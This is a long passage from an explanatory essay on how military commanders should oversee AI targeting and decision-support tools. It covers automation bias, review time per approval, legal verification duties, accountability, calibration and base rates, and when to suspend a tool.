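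Suppose a program finds forty buildings that might house an enemy headquarters and displays the three with the highest scores. A commander who picks the top one even though the pictures on the screen fit the second better is showing automation bias. In the triage trap, the headquarters is in the building that the program ranked twenty-third, so the commander can't find it by studying the three pictures, however carefully.

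Omitting the right building from the list and failing to recognise it there need different remedies. Suppose a list of three buildings includes the right one in 80 per cent of cases, and the commander then recognises it 90 per cent of the time. The commander would choose the right building in 72 per cent of cases (0.8 × 0.9). Training in scepticism could raise this to 80 per cent at most. A list of ten might include the right building 95 per cent of the time, but the commander would have less time to consider each one and might recognise the right one only 80 per cent of the time. The result would be 76 per cent, a modest gain that would disappear if confusion from the longer list lowered recognition to about 76 per cent.

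An enemy who learns what the program ranks highly can exploit a short list. Three good decoys would be enough to push the real headquarters off the screen. Talbert saw a simpler version of this problem while playing on the enemy side in a training exercise. That side's software was searching a hotel's camera footage for a man from the other team, who left by a side exit, lightly disguised and with his head down. The software gave that camera a low priority and ranked stronger matches elsewhere above it. After another sensor suggested that the man had gone, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised his uneven walk. The analyst could correct the error because the software had kept the low-ranked footage.

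However, human staffs have always filtered options too. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes target selection as a multi-stage process that gradually narrows a pool of candidates. A commander should therefore compare the staff's filtering with the machine's and ask which one someone can inspect.

Software has some advantages over a human planner. It can store all forty buildings with their scores, and an analyst can change a setting and see which buildings move up the ranking. A planner may not remember why they dropped an idea, or may give a more respectable reason than the real one. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* adds that carefully set rules can be more consistent than an individual under stress, especially in unfamiliar situations, where intuition is most likely to fail.

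But a commander can question a planner, whereas even a model's developers may find its scores hard to explain. The stored list also helps only if somebody reads it. Talbert wants doctrine to specify when software must show competing explanations, other targets or its uncertainty, even if this takes longer. A staff could also have an analyst examine a small random sample of the 37 rejected buildings each day. If the analyst kept finding strong candidates, the commander would know that the filter was removing real choices.

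### The better the tool, the less people watch it

Even when the right option is on the screen, the person approving it may have stopped looking closely. Automation researchers call this the control problem. People who supervise a reliable machine tend to become complacent, rely on it too much or doubt their own judgement. Researchers have found this effect over decades of studies in aviation, shipping, driving and industrial plants. It seems to affect experts as much as novices, and training does little to remove it.

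In her classic 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She also saw a problem that better concentration would not solve. If an organisation uses a computer because human judgement is not good enough for the task, the human supervisor has no sound basis for deciding which of the computer's outputs to accept.

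The control problem can make a better tool more dangerous. In the following invented figures, analysts relax as a detector improves.

| Errors per 1,000 recommendations | Share that analysts catch | Errors that get through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 80% | 40 |
| 100 | 40% | 60 |
| 20 | 20% | 16 |

Cutting the number of errors from 200 to 100 makes the arrangement worse, because the analysts now miss more than half of them. At 20 errors the arrangement is safer than before, even though the analysts contribute little. The most dangerous tool is therefore one that is good enough to win people's trust but still makes many mistakes. The experiments on cadets and soldiers were too short to show where military tools fall on this scale.

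Adding a second person may help less than expected. People who share a monitoring task tend to put in less effort, each assuming the other will catch any mistakes. The second check is more likely to be useful if the second person judges the evidence before learning what the first decided.

Designers can also arrange the work so that people stay attentive. In a "catch trial", the software plants a known error among the real recommendations to test whether analysts notice it. If 20 false launchers are planted in a shift and the analysts reject 12, the staff learns that the analysts are catching about 60 per cent of such errors. The analysts learn that the next recommendation may be a test. The technique keeps them attentive by making a reliable tool seem less reliable. It looks promising, but researchers have not established how well it works. In targeting, the software would have to remove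 every planted target before the list reached the guns.

People may also be more careful when they know someone will review their work. In a 2000 study by Skitka and colleagues, participants showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance, although later reviewers did not consider the result conclusive.

Talbert suggests hiding the machine's confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgement, and requiring whoever authorises a strike to explain in one sentence why the target meets the criteria at that moment. He also wants challenging a target to be as easy as approving it, because people will usually approve if challenging takes five clicks and approving takes one. Hiding the score only partly helps, since the analyst still sees the label. Talbert acknowledges that officers may start pasting in a stock phrase instead of writing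 a reason.

Another approach is to limit what the machine can do alone. In 2018, New Zealand's accident insurer was preparing software that could accept simple injury claims but never decline one. Doubtful claims would go to staff, so people would spend their time on the cases where a mistake would hurt someone. A targeting program could work similarly if it could remove a site from the list by itself but needed a person's approval to add one. Without supervision, it could still wrongly remove a military target, and soldiers could die as a result, but it could not add a school.

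### Seconds for each approval

Attention also takes time. One officer working without a break has 60 minutes in each hour to divide among incoming recommendations. Suppose a proper check takes four minutes: two to compare the image with older ones, one to search the records of nearby sites and one to find out how recent the report is.

| Recommendations an hour | Seconds for each | Share the officer could check properly |
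| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 240 | 100% |
| 60 | 60 | 25% |
| 180 | 20 | 8% |
| 360 | 10 | 4% |

The third row matches the 20 seconds that some Israeli officers reported spending on each of Lavender's names. At 60 recommendations an hour, an officer who checks each one properly falls behind by 45 an hour, or 540 over a 12-hour shift. Few superiors would tolerate that backlog for long. Oxford Political Review's *Governing Acceleration* (2026) describes how disagreement can look reckless and delay can look incompetent when a system presents its recommendations as high-confidence assessments.

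These are averages, though, and a sensible officer would spend longer on the harder items. Suppose 50 of the 60 recommendations concern guns in open country and take 30 seconds each, or 25 minutes. That leaves 35 minutes for the ten recommendations in towns, or three and a half minutes each, which is close to the time a proper check takes. Software can help by sorting the easy cases from the hard ones and searching the records automatically.

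The commander can also control how quickly recommendations arrive. Four officers could properly check 60 an hour, so an army with only one available could set the software to pass on 15. If a headquarters lets through more recommendations than its people can properly check, it has accepted a lower standard of checking, even if no one ordered it. The enemy sometimes sets the pace, as when shells are already falling, but on many days the army sets it through its own schedule or its wish to strike more targets.

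### When every target is lawful

In "Military AI and the Specter of the Limitless War" (in International Law Studies' *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law*, 2026), Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky raise an objection that would apply even if every recommendation were accurate and every officer had plenty of time.

The law of armed conflict does not oblige an army to attack every lawful target, and armies have usually attacked far fewer than the law allows. Commanders hold back for moral or practical reasons, and until recently their staffs could not find most of the targets. Shany and Shereshevsky argue that decision support systems remove this limit on finding targets. Shereshevsky imagines a human staff that identifies 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day.

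Fifty targets a day is 18,250 a year, more than 180 times as many as 100 a year. One officer working an eight-hour day would have nearly ten minutes for each, so the officer could examine every target carefully, conclude correctly that each attack was lawful, and approve them all. The law requires the expected harm to civilians to be weighed separately for each attack. If each strike killed one civilian on average, deaths would rise from 100 a year to 18,250 without anyone having decided that the larger number was acceptable.

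Commanders don't have to strike every target on a longer list, however, and shells and aircraft remain scarce. An army that can strike only 100 targets could use a list of 18,250 to choose those that matter most and endanger the fewest civilians, in which case better information would make the campaign more restrained. The outcome depends on whether commanders choose from the list or try to strike everything on it. Shereshevsky thinks the danger is greatest where the two sides hate each other, because moral and practical restraint is weakest there. He also calls the argument theoretical and leaves open whether such armies would destroy much less without the software.

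Shany and Shereshevsky consider changing the law. One option is to presume that a strike assisted by such software is illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed number. Another is to allow strikes that harm civilians only against high-value targets. States would have to agree on what "high-value" means, and a defender might respond by moving more of its forces among civilians. An army could also try to avoid the rule by having an analyst nominate the machine's target again by hand.

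Without a new treaty, a commander could set a daily ceiling on strikes or on expected civilian deaths, alongside the high-payoff target list. People would then decide the scale of the campaign as well as each strike in it.

### What an approval should rest on

Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon's Law of War Manual also requires feasible precautions to verify targets. Those who plan or decide on an attack still have this duty when a machine recommends the target.

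In the Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026), Captain Megan Ezekannagha, an artillery officer, describes the precautions the manual expects. Examples include reviewing how accurate and reliable the supporting information is, checking the location against lists of protected and sensitive sites, and gathering more information, perhaps with a drone. Staff should also review previously approved targets at reasonable intervals and when circumstances change. Such a review could have exposed the old record behind the Minab strike.

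How much checking is "feasible" depends on the situation. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) interprets a precaution as feasible when its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantage. Time spent on review counts as a disadvantage because the same officers will process fewer targets. Suppose an extra check would halve the number of civilian sites or people that a tool wrongly proposes as targets. For a tool that is wrong in 20 of every 100 recommendations, the check prevents ten mistakes per 100. For a tool that is wrong in one of every 100, it prevents one mistake per 200. The law may therefore require the check for the first tool but not for the second.

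A commander who doesn't know how often a tool is wrong cannot tell how much checking the law requires, so Wolf treats measuring the error rate as the first precaution. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) similarly concludes that commanders must assess the reliability of the AI system as well as verify the target. A battalion commander cannot audit a neural network, so in practice somebody higher up has to test it and pass on the results.

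Wolf also distinguishes two ways to catch a mistake. The officer can look at some of the machine's data and ask whether the result seems right, a check that depends heavily on time and training. The officer can also use evidence that the machine did not have, as Lavender's operators reportedly did when they checked a person's sex. A recent drone picture or a call to a unit that can see the building would usually reveal more.

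Ezekannagha writes that officers who fire back at guns that have just shelled them may have to act on incomplete information, and that the law allows them to take fewer precautions if they judge in good faith. The standard is higher when a staff has hours to plan. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) adds that an army that deliberately shortens the time for checking cannot use the lack of time as an excuse.

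Approval also means little if the person can only accept or reject a finished fire order. Ezekannagha argues that operators must be able to edit the order, such as by changing the type or number of shells. Otherwise the system has in effect decided how much force is acceptable. She also asks whether a commander who ignores an available tool might breach the duty to assess information in good faith. The law does not require armies to buy any particular technology, but an officer could find it hard to defend never having opened an available program that would have shown a school.

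### Who answers for a wrong recommendation

A machine cannot stand trial, so people worry that nobody will answer for its mistakes. The law holds commanders responsible in two main ways. First, they answer for attacks they approve themselves. Second, under the doctrine of command responsibility, reflected in Articles 86 and 87 of the same protocol, they can answer for crimes by subordinates that they knew or should have known about and did not try to prevent or punish. Software is not a subordinate in this sense, so a commander who approves its recommendation comes under the first rule.

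A mistake that kills civilians is not necessarily a crime, because a court would normally need to find intent or at least serious disregard for the risk. An officer who checked carefully and was still wrong may be guilty of nothing. Some commentators would close this gap with strict liability, or liability without proof of fault. Scharf and Bazzy (2026) reject this in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*. Strict liability would treat an officer who made every feasible check like one who made none.

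Blame can also fall too heavily on the last person involved in a decision. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) write in *Integrators at War* that after a failure people usually blame either the developers' design or the user's error, and overlook the integrators, who fit the software into an organisation. The article concerns decisions to go to war, but a headquarters has integrators too. If one of them connects Maven to an outdated database or sets a threshold too low, hundreds of officers may receive bad recommendations, and an inquiry that examines only the final approval will miss the cause.

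An army can reduce this risk by recording who chose each setting, who tested the model and who approved the target. The Lieber Institute article recommends naming a responsible person at each level of command and specifying who may change the no-strike lists or the limits on civilian harm. These records would show which earlier choices the approving officer could have known about, but they would not excuse that officer.

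### Ninety seconds without a standard

In the Australian scene from The Cove, an officer has ninety seconds to authorise a strike and thirty for legal advice, and invents a procedure on the spot. The strike goes well, but the officer thinks about it for six months. According to the article, the officer was lucky, and without a published standard the next officer may improvise badly.

The article applies the same argument to Lavender. An army that uses such recommendations on a large scale needs a written procedure that outsiders can examine afterwards, regardless of whether Israeli officers had 20 seconds or 200, or whether the error rate was 10 per cent or 1.

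The paper offers five draft procedures for units to try. In one, the operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the name of the model and the source of the data, and the commander acknowledges each. Another requires a warning flag when the model has recently changed, another requires a second person to authorise riskier strikes, and another requires a review afterwards. The fifth gives the legal officer five questions, starting with whether the unit can verify the target without relying on the AI.

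With thirty seconds for advice, the legal officer would have six seconds per question. That is too little time to investigate a building, so the script can work only if the staff has most of the answers before the recommendation arrives. The staff can establish in advance which rules of engagement apply and how the partner's model has performed, but not whether a family has just walked into the building.

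If an officer still can't answer that last question when time runs out, approving is a guess. The article reminds readers, "You can say no." Officers are more likely to believe this if their superiors have already told them that letting a target go for lack of evidence will not count against them.

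## How can a commander judge how far to rely on a particular tool?

An officer with ninety seconds to approve a strike has no time to work out how reliable the software is. A commander can do much of that work beforehand by assessing how often the tool is right in the place where the unit will use it. For labels, staff can estimate this rate as a number. Forecasts and plans need a different kind of assessment, and few of the proposed methods have been tested in military settings.

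### One detector in two sectors

Suppose a model searches satellite images for artillery. It flags 95 per cent of the guns (its hit rate, s) and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everything else (its false-alarm rate, f). An officer might conclude that any alert is 95 per cent likely to be right. But the chance also depends on the base rate, b, which here is the share of all objects in the images that are guns:

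chance that an alert is right = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

The fraction divides the share of objects that produce correct alerts by the share that produce any alert. The same detector gives very different results per 1,000 objects in a quiet rear sector and along an enemy gun line.

| | Quiet sector | Gun line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guns among 1,000 objects | 20 (2%) | 300 (30%) |
| Guns flagged | 19 | 285 |
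| Other objects flagged | 49 | 35 |
| Chance that an alert is right | 28% | 89% |
| Chance that an unflagged object is a gun | 0.1% | 2.2% |

The last row shows the opposite pattern. An officer who moves from the quiet sector to the gun line should trust the alerts more but be slower to assume that an unflagged object is harmless.

In the quiet sector, a better hit rate hardly helps. If the detector found every gun, an alert would be right 29 per cent of the time instead of 28. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to 1 would raise that figure from 28 to 66 per cent. A commander who expects few targets should therefore ask about false alarms first.

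A veterinary study found the same effect with a real tool. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested software that looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs. It was right in 94 per cent of its yes-or-no judgements. But only about 7 per cent of the possible findings were present, and when the software flagged a finding, it was right only 52 per cent of the time.

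The hit rate and false-alarm rate must be measured on images whose contents are already known, preferably images that resemble the sector. A false-alarm rate measured in open desert may be too low for farmland full of long machinery. To estimate the base rate, analysts could closely examine a random sample of objects in the sector, whether or not the detector flagged them. This will rarely give an exact figure. If the base rate is between 1 and 5 per cent, an alert from this detector is right between 16 and 50 per cent of the time. That range is wide, but even its upper end is too low for a commander to treat an alert as nearly certain and fire on it alone.

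The staff should measure its own people the same way. Brigadier General Richard Ross Coffman said in Breaking Defense's *The Art of Command, The Science of AI* (2019) that soldiers scanning through a gunsight pick up only 80 to 85 per cent of targets.

A second source can help more than a better model. Suppose a separate radar search flags 90 per cent of guns and 10 per cent of other objects. If it also flags an object that the first detector marked in the quiet sector, the same formula, with 28 per cent as the new base rate, gives a 78 per cent chance that the object is a gun.

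This works only if the two sources make their mistakes independently. A metal decoy may fool both, and three reports based on one drone's video count as one source. In *AI for Military Decision-Making*, Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) warn that when one sensor supplies most of the data from an area, both people and computers can rely on it too heavily.

### When a second look is worth the delay

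Even a good estimate of p, the chance that an alert is right, does not settle whether to act on it, because a mistake and a delay have different costs. If a second look would settle the matter, it is worth taking when:

(1 − p) × cost of an error > cost of the delay

The rule covers only checks beyond those the law requires. A staff must first do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and may not do less to save time or ammunition. The losses counted below therefore exclude harm to civilians, and the examples assume that the staff has already met this duty.

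Suppose that a battery loses the equivalent of 40 shells if it fires at the wrong object, counting the ammunition and the need to move after giving away its position. If it waits for a drone, it loses the equivalent of 10, because a real gun might leave. In the quiet sector, the expected loss from firing is 0.72 × 40, or about 29 shells, so the battery should wait. On the gun line, it is 0.11 × 40, or about 4, so the battery should fire.

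If a friendly supply column might be nearby, an error could mean a loss equivalent to 400 shells. The expected loss on the gun line is then 44 shells, so the battery should wait there too. The alert is as reliable as before, but the battery should now act on it only if it is at least 97.5 per cent likely to be right, up from 75 per cent.

A second look rarely catches every error, and a poor check is worth less time than a good one, even when the stakes are high. If an error would waste 150 shells, the expected loss on the gun line is about 16 shells, which justifies waiting for the drone if its camera would expose every error. If the camera would expose only half of them, waiting saves about 8 shells, which is not enough to make up for the delay.

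Probasco and colleagues recall a simpler rule that General Colin Powell made famous. Under it, a commander decides with between 40 and 70 per cent of the information, because waiting for more often means deciding too late. The rule is easy to remember and guards against endless checking. However, nobody can tell what share of the information they have, and the limits stay the same whether a mistake would waste a few shells or hit a friendly column.

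The costs in the second-look rule are guesses too. The rule is mainly useful during planning, when a staff can agree on rough figures and turn them into instructions such as "in the eastern sector, fire only after a second source confirms". The officer on shift then follows the instruction without doing any arithmetic.

### Does a score of 0.9 mean nine times in ten?

Coffman wanted every piece of machine information to come with a confidence score. Research suggests that such scores can help. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on house prices in which showing a model's confidence made people's trust in it better calibrated. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), users who saw the AI's confidence relied on it more when it was right and less when it was wrong.

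A tool's confidence scores are useful only if they match how often it is right. Fogliato and colleagues told the radiologists in their study that the software's scores might not. A staff can check by grouping past outputs by score and counting how many in each group were correct. The result is called a reliability table, and the one shown here uses invented figures.

| Average stated confidence | Detections | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
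| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 15 points |
| 75% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 5 points |
| 55% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 0 points |

This tool is overconfident when it sounds most certain. An officer who sees 0.95 on the screen should read it as about 0.8.

Expected calibration error sums up the table in one number, the average gap weighted by the number of detections in each group. Here it is (100 × 15 + 60 × 5 + 40 × 0) / 200, or 9 percentage points. Lower is better, but a low figure doesn't make a tool useful. The tool in the table was right in 144 of 200 cases, or 72 per cent. If it had given every detection a score of 72 per cent, its calibration error would have been zero, but the scores would not have helped anyone tell a correct detection from a wrong one.

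The average can also conceal poor performance in particular conditions. Of the 100 detections in the top row, the tool might have got 49 of 50 right in open country and only 31 of 50 right in woods. A unit about to fight in woods needs a separate table for woods. But dividing the record leaves fewer cases in each group, so chance affects the results more. A tool that is right 90 per cent of the time will get eight or fewer right in about a quarter of batches of ten.

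Someone also has to find out which detections were correct. If the staff checks only the ones it fired on, the table will leave out those that analysts rejected or ignored. Sending a drone to check a random sample of all detections avoids this, although it uses flying hours that the operations staff will want for other tasks.

### When the record goes out of date

A reliability table records past performance, so it can be badly wrong after a distribution shift. Suppose a detector got 450 of 500 detections right in autumn, or 90 per cent. Snow then falls, and it gets 12 of the next 20 right. The combined record is 462 out of 520, or 89 per cent, which hides the drop to 60 per cent in winter. If the tool were still right 90 per cent of the time, it would get 12 or fewer right in less than one in a thousand batches of 20.

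The staff should therefore start a new table whenever the season, the terrain, the enemy's methods or the software changes, and keep the old one for comparison. They should treat the scores as unverified until the new table has enough cases.

Researchers are trying to make confidence scores more reliable when conditions differ from those in the training data. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) tested a training method on images with increasing levels of such difference, and the method's calibration error stayed below that of most rival methods at every level. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) addressed a similar problem in software that detects objects in three dimensions. Such methods might make scores more reliable in snow or against unfamiliar camouflage.

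They are less likely to help against decoys. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) covers changes in the inputs, such as new kinds of picture, but not changes in the relationship between input and answer. An enemy who moves bridging equipment as a bluff changes that relationship.

### Pfaff's move from reliability to fit

The methods described so far need cases with known answers, but for forecasts and plans those answers are scarce or arrive too late. Some forecasts, such as where a missile will land, can rest on physical laws. Probasco and colleagues advise extra scrutiny for all the others. They write that analysts have adequately validated few military models that are not based on physics, although staffs still find these models useful for structuring a decision and challenging assumptions.

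Anthony Pfaff, a retired colonel who directs research at the US Army War College, proposes another standard in *From Reliability to Fit* (2026). He accepts past accuracy as a good basis for trusting a tool that labels vehicles, but not for trusting one that writes plans, because a plan's result is a poor guide to its quality.

Pfaff would therefore judge the people, software, data and procedures together, by how well they fit the unit's situation. The fit has to be good enough for the particular mission and better than the enemy's, but it need not be perfect, just as a predator can survive without catching everything it chases.

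The approach has three parts. Representation concerns whether the system presents the relevant facts accurately and clearly. Inference concerns whether people and software together produce explanations that are plausible, consistent and useful for deciding what to do. Adaptation concerns whether they revise those explanations as results come in.

The longer version, *Fighting with Data*, opens with an example in which software detects that some armoured vehicles are too spread out for a defence and too irregular for an attack. Soldiers suggest that the formation may be a feint, or may be guarding something valuable such as air defences. They then have the software look for radio signals and supply vehicles that would support either explanation, and it updates its assessment as evidence arrives. A reliability score would add little here, because the software helped by prompting a good question.

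Pfaff also borrows five questions from the logician Douglas Walton for judging plans. Could another course of action reach the same goal? Is the chosen course the best available? Should the commander consider other goals? Is the goal achievable? Would achieving it have consequences that matter? A staff can ask these without knowing how the model works, and asking the second would probably have exposed a plan that ignored limits on resources.

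### Can anyone measure fit?

Pfaff proposes thirteen measures across the three parts. A few are based on counts. For example, a staff could record how often the software receives data unlike anything in its training, or how much radio traffic it generates that an enemy could detect.

Pfaff suggests using the F1 score to measure how well software spots unusual patterns. The score combines precision (the share of alerts that are right) with recall (the share of real cases that the software finds), but it also depends on the base rate. The same artillery detector would score 0.92 on the gun line and 0.43 in the quiet sector. Commanders should therefore compare F1 scores only when they come from similar conditions.

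Most of the other measures depend on officers' opinions. To measure plausibility, people list the competing explanations and score each by how far it accounts for, ignores or contradicts the evidence. Pfaff concedes that the measure of how well an explanation guides action may be subjective, because it depends on how much risk the commander will accept. He also concedes that nobody can fully assess a decision until it has been carried out. He proposes rescoring everything in each cycle and watching the trend.

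With this method, a wrong theory can still score well and keep scoring well over time. In 1973 the Israeli theory that Egypt would not attack would probably have scored well on plausibility and coherence, because it explained Egypt's exercises along the Suez Canal and agreed with what analysts already believed. Tracking its scores over time would not have helped, because the theory went on explaining each new exercise until the day of the attack.

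The other weakness concerns "cognitive resonance", a measure Pfaff takes from the researchers Attila Putnoki and Tamás Orosz. It runs from 0 to 1 and rises as a system's recommendations come closer to the decision-maker's preferences and expectations. Software that always recommended what a general already wanted would therefore score close to 1. Pfaff warns elsewhere in the monograph that trusting a system because it agrees with experience can reinforce people's biases, and relying on this measure seems to carry the same risk.

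An army could test whether fit measures anything. Several officers would independently score the same systems before a series of war games against a free-thinking opponent. If their scores for a system differed widely, the scores would depend more on the officers than on the system. If they agreed, researchers could check whether higher-scoring systems won more often. This test would judge the scores by their reliability, the standard that Pfaff wants to move beyond. Without such a test, though, a commander has little reason to prefer fit to an experienced officer's opinion.

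When a tool forecasts that the enemy will cross a river, the staff can look for other signs of a crossing, such as fuel stocks near the ford. They can also remove one report from the data and run the forecast again. If the tool no longer predicts a crossing, the forecast depended on that report, and the officers can decide how far they trust its source.

### What to settle before a unit relies on a tool

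CSET suggests that commanders begin by asking which tasks and conditions the tool was built for, how old its data are and what is missing from them, and who will read the output. Software that learned to find flooded buildings in Houston would not necessarily find them in Germany or Russia. A program that summarises reports for a trained intelligence officer may be unsafe for a general who lacks the background to notice what it left out.

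CSET recommends that commanders decide when and where the unit may use the tool, train and qualify its operators, regularly certify the whole unit, appoint a responsible AI officer, and keep a record of incidents. The AI officer would work much like a unit's safety officer, and operators who support lethal decisions would take an examination for an official qualification. Most of this is sensible, and much of it copies what armies already do for weapons, but CSET offers no trial showing that these measures reduce mistakes with software.

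A supplier can replace a model at short notice, so a unit that certified with one version should at least repeat a brief test with the next.

To certify a unit, an army also has to define good use of a tool. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a useful definition: the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Measuring this requires two figures for each unit: the share of incorrect recommendations it accepts and the share of correct ones it rejects.

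Other units could learn from incident records where a tool has failed. Probasco and colleagues want a central collection that operators can search, with some reports made public. In *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, Mackiewicz (2026) proposes independent boards to investigate every failure that involves AI. Incident records can reveal new kinds of error, but commanders cannot calculate an error rate from them unless the records also include the total number of recommendations.

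### Judging before the machine does

Writing down one's own view before seeing the machine's recommendation is the practical measure supported by the most evidence, though almost all of that evidence comes from outside the military.

An experiment in medicine shows why a commander might need to make this judgement. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82 per cent to 46 per cent among the most experienced radiologists, and from 80 per cent to 20 per cent among the least experienced. The suggestions were simulated, and the first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest.

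In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that "cognitive forcing" measures, which interrupt automatic agreement, reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. Soldiers may find ways round a procedure they dislike.

The study of dogs' X-rays tested whether it matters when radiologists see the software's findings. Eleven radiologists saw the findings together with the image, while eight recorded a diagnosis before seeing them. Both groups took about 190 seconds per image on average, so recording a diagnosis first added no measurable time. Judging first also made the radiologists more independent of the software. When the software flagged a finding, those who had judged first reported it 65 per cent of the time, compared with 71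 per cent for those who saw the flag from the start.

Independence had a price, however. On the findings where experts usually agree, these were the shares of correct answers:

| | Saw the AI at once | Judged first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

People who judged first did better when the software was wrong but worse when it was right. By these figures, judging first improves overall accuracy only if the software is wrong more than a third of the time. Across all findings, the software alone was right 94 per cent of the time, the group that judged first 90 per cent, and the other group 91 per cent. The difference between the two groups is too small to mean much with so few people.

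Those who judged first also seldom changed their minds, revising only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses and about 5 per cent of those where the software disagreed with them. An officer who has committed to an answer may likewise defend it against the tool's recommendation, replacing automation bias with algorithm aversion.

Other results are mixed. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted medical images and could change their answer after seeing the AI's. Correct AI advice raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and wrong advice lowered it by 4.8, or by 9.6 among students. So people who judge first can still learn from a machine, but wrong advice can also mislead them, especially if they are inexperienced. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing measures failed to reduce bias in judgements about whether psychiatric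 patients would be violent.

Telling people to take more care is no substitute. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants deliberated longer when the stakes were higher, but if anything they followed wrong advice more often. That difference was not statistically significant.

The evidence supports having users judge for themselves before they see the tool's answer on tasks where the tool is often wrong or a false alarm would do great harm, such as identifying a building in a town. Where a tool is clearly better than its users, judging independently mostly adds human mistakes, so the evidence does not support doing it for every detection.

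When the analyst and the tool disagree, the analyst's answer should not automatically be accepted. The disagreement is a good reason to send a drone to check or ask a colleague. Recording how sure analysts felt would show how firmly they hold their first answers. In an analysis from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer 82 per cent of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 36 per cent when they were most confident. The staff can use another reliability table to check whether its analysts' confidence is justified.

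### Someone whose job is to disagree

Judging first protects one analyst's opinion, but software can also change how members of a staff talk to one another. Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist writing for the Modern War Institute, describes NASA experiments in which some flight crews used an electronic checklist that prompted decisions. When the prompts were wrong, those crews followed wrong cues more often and talked less before deciding than crews with paper checklists.

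A commander can force some of that conversation to happen by assigning one officer to play devil's advocate and argue that the recommendation is wrong. According to *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), this technique can lead to better and more creative decisions, but people often argue weakly for a view they do not hold. The paper also cites an experiment in which a language model played devil's advocate for groups making risk predictions and improved their decisions under the right conditions.

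Researchers could check whether those predictions were right, but there is no answer key for a river crossing. A dissenting program built on the model that wrote the plan may also miss the same problems. It would be more promising to give the dissenter separate evidence, such as prisoners' statements that nobody has entered into the system, and enough time to develop a rival explanation. Even so, the October 2023 attack surprised Israel despite its permanent unit for dissent, so a commander should not count on one officer's objections to catch a mistake.

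### Conditions for switching the tool off

CSET advises that commanders be able to reverse a decision to use a tool, and that they adjust its settings or stop using it as conditions change. Its example is the Navy's Close-in Weapon System, a gun that defends ships against missiles. The gun can fire by itself, but crews turn on that setting only under strict conditions and by a familiar procedure.

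A headquarters could write similar conditions for its software. Some would be events, such as heavy snow, the loss of a main sensor, an unannounced new version of the model or proof that the enemy is using decoys. Others would depend on the results of regular checks. Suppose analysts on the gun line check 20 random alerts a day, and the staff suspends the detector if six or more are wrong. If 89 per cent of alerts are still right, the staff would suspend a sound detector on about one day in 57. If accuracy fell to 60 per cent, there would be an 87 per cent chance that the staff would suspend the detector on the first day.

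A commander can suspend part of a tool and keep the rest. The staff might hide the labels but keep the images, or keep a language model's summaries but stop using its plans. Breaking Defense notes that an "off" switch gives little control if the process is too fast or too complex for people to follow, so someone with the authority to suspend the tool has to watch for the conditions that call for it.

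No published trial shows whether written conditions lead staffs to switch tools off at the right time. Soldiers of XVIII Airborne Corps turned off algorithms whose accuracy was falling, but they did so in exercises, with developers close by. Hay wants the Army to run experiments at its combat training centres to learn how confidence scores, ranked lists and coloured warnings affect soldiers' decisions, including when the soldiers are tired. The same experiments could test the decision to turn a tool back on. That decision should require a fresh set of checked alerts, not just the developers' assurance that they have fixed the problem.

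## What must soldiers still be able to do without the machine?

A staff that switches off a failing tool has to do the work itself. Soldiers can also lose a tool when generators run out of fuel, shells destroy computers, or an enemy jams radios and satellite signals. The U.S. Army's *Momentum Through Mastery*, an article about training sergeants, warns that in large-scale combat the enemy may jam GPS and that digital command systems may go down.

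Soldiers also need skill while the tool is working, so that they can check its output. Suppose a detector labels 100 vehicles as launchers and is wrong about ten of them. An analyst who judges 90 per cent of vehicles correctly, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, would reject nine of the ten false labels and nine of the 90 true ones. Only one of the 82 approved targets would then be false. An analyst who can only guess would reject half of each group. Five of the 50 approved targets would be false, the same 10 per cent error rate as before, and the analyst would have rejected 45 real launchers.

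### Where the competence line might fall

Reid wants the Army to draw a "competence line" that sorts tasks into three groups: those that should move to machines, those that people and machines should do together, and those that soldiers must master unaided. Commanders would decide where each task belongs, then train and test their soldiers accordingly.

Many tasks have parts that belong in different groups. For land navigation, target identification and writing a course of action, the line might fall like this:

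| Task | Machine | People and machine together | Soldiers unaided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Land navigation | Tracking position on routine journeys | Choosing a route | Reaching a point with map and compass |
| Target identification | Searching satellite images of a whole region | Confirming a detection | Recognising vehicles, protected buildings and people who are surrendering |
| Writing a course of action | Calculating fuel, distances and timings | Drafting and war-gaming several options | Turning a mission into one simple, workable plan |

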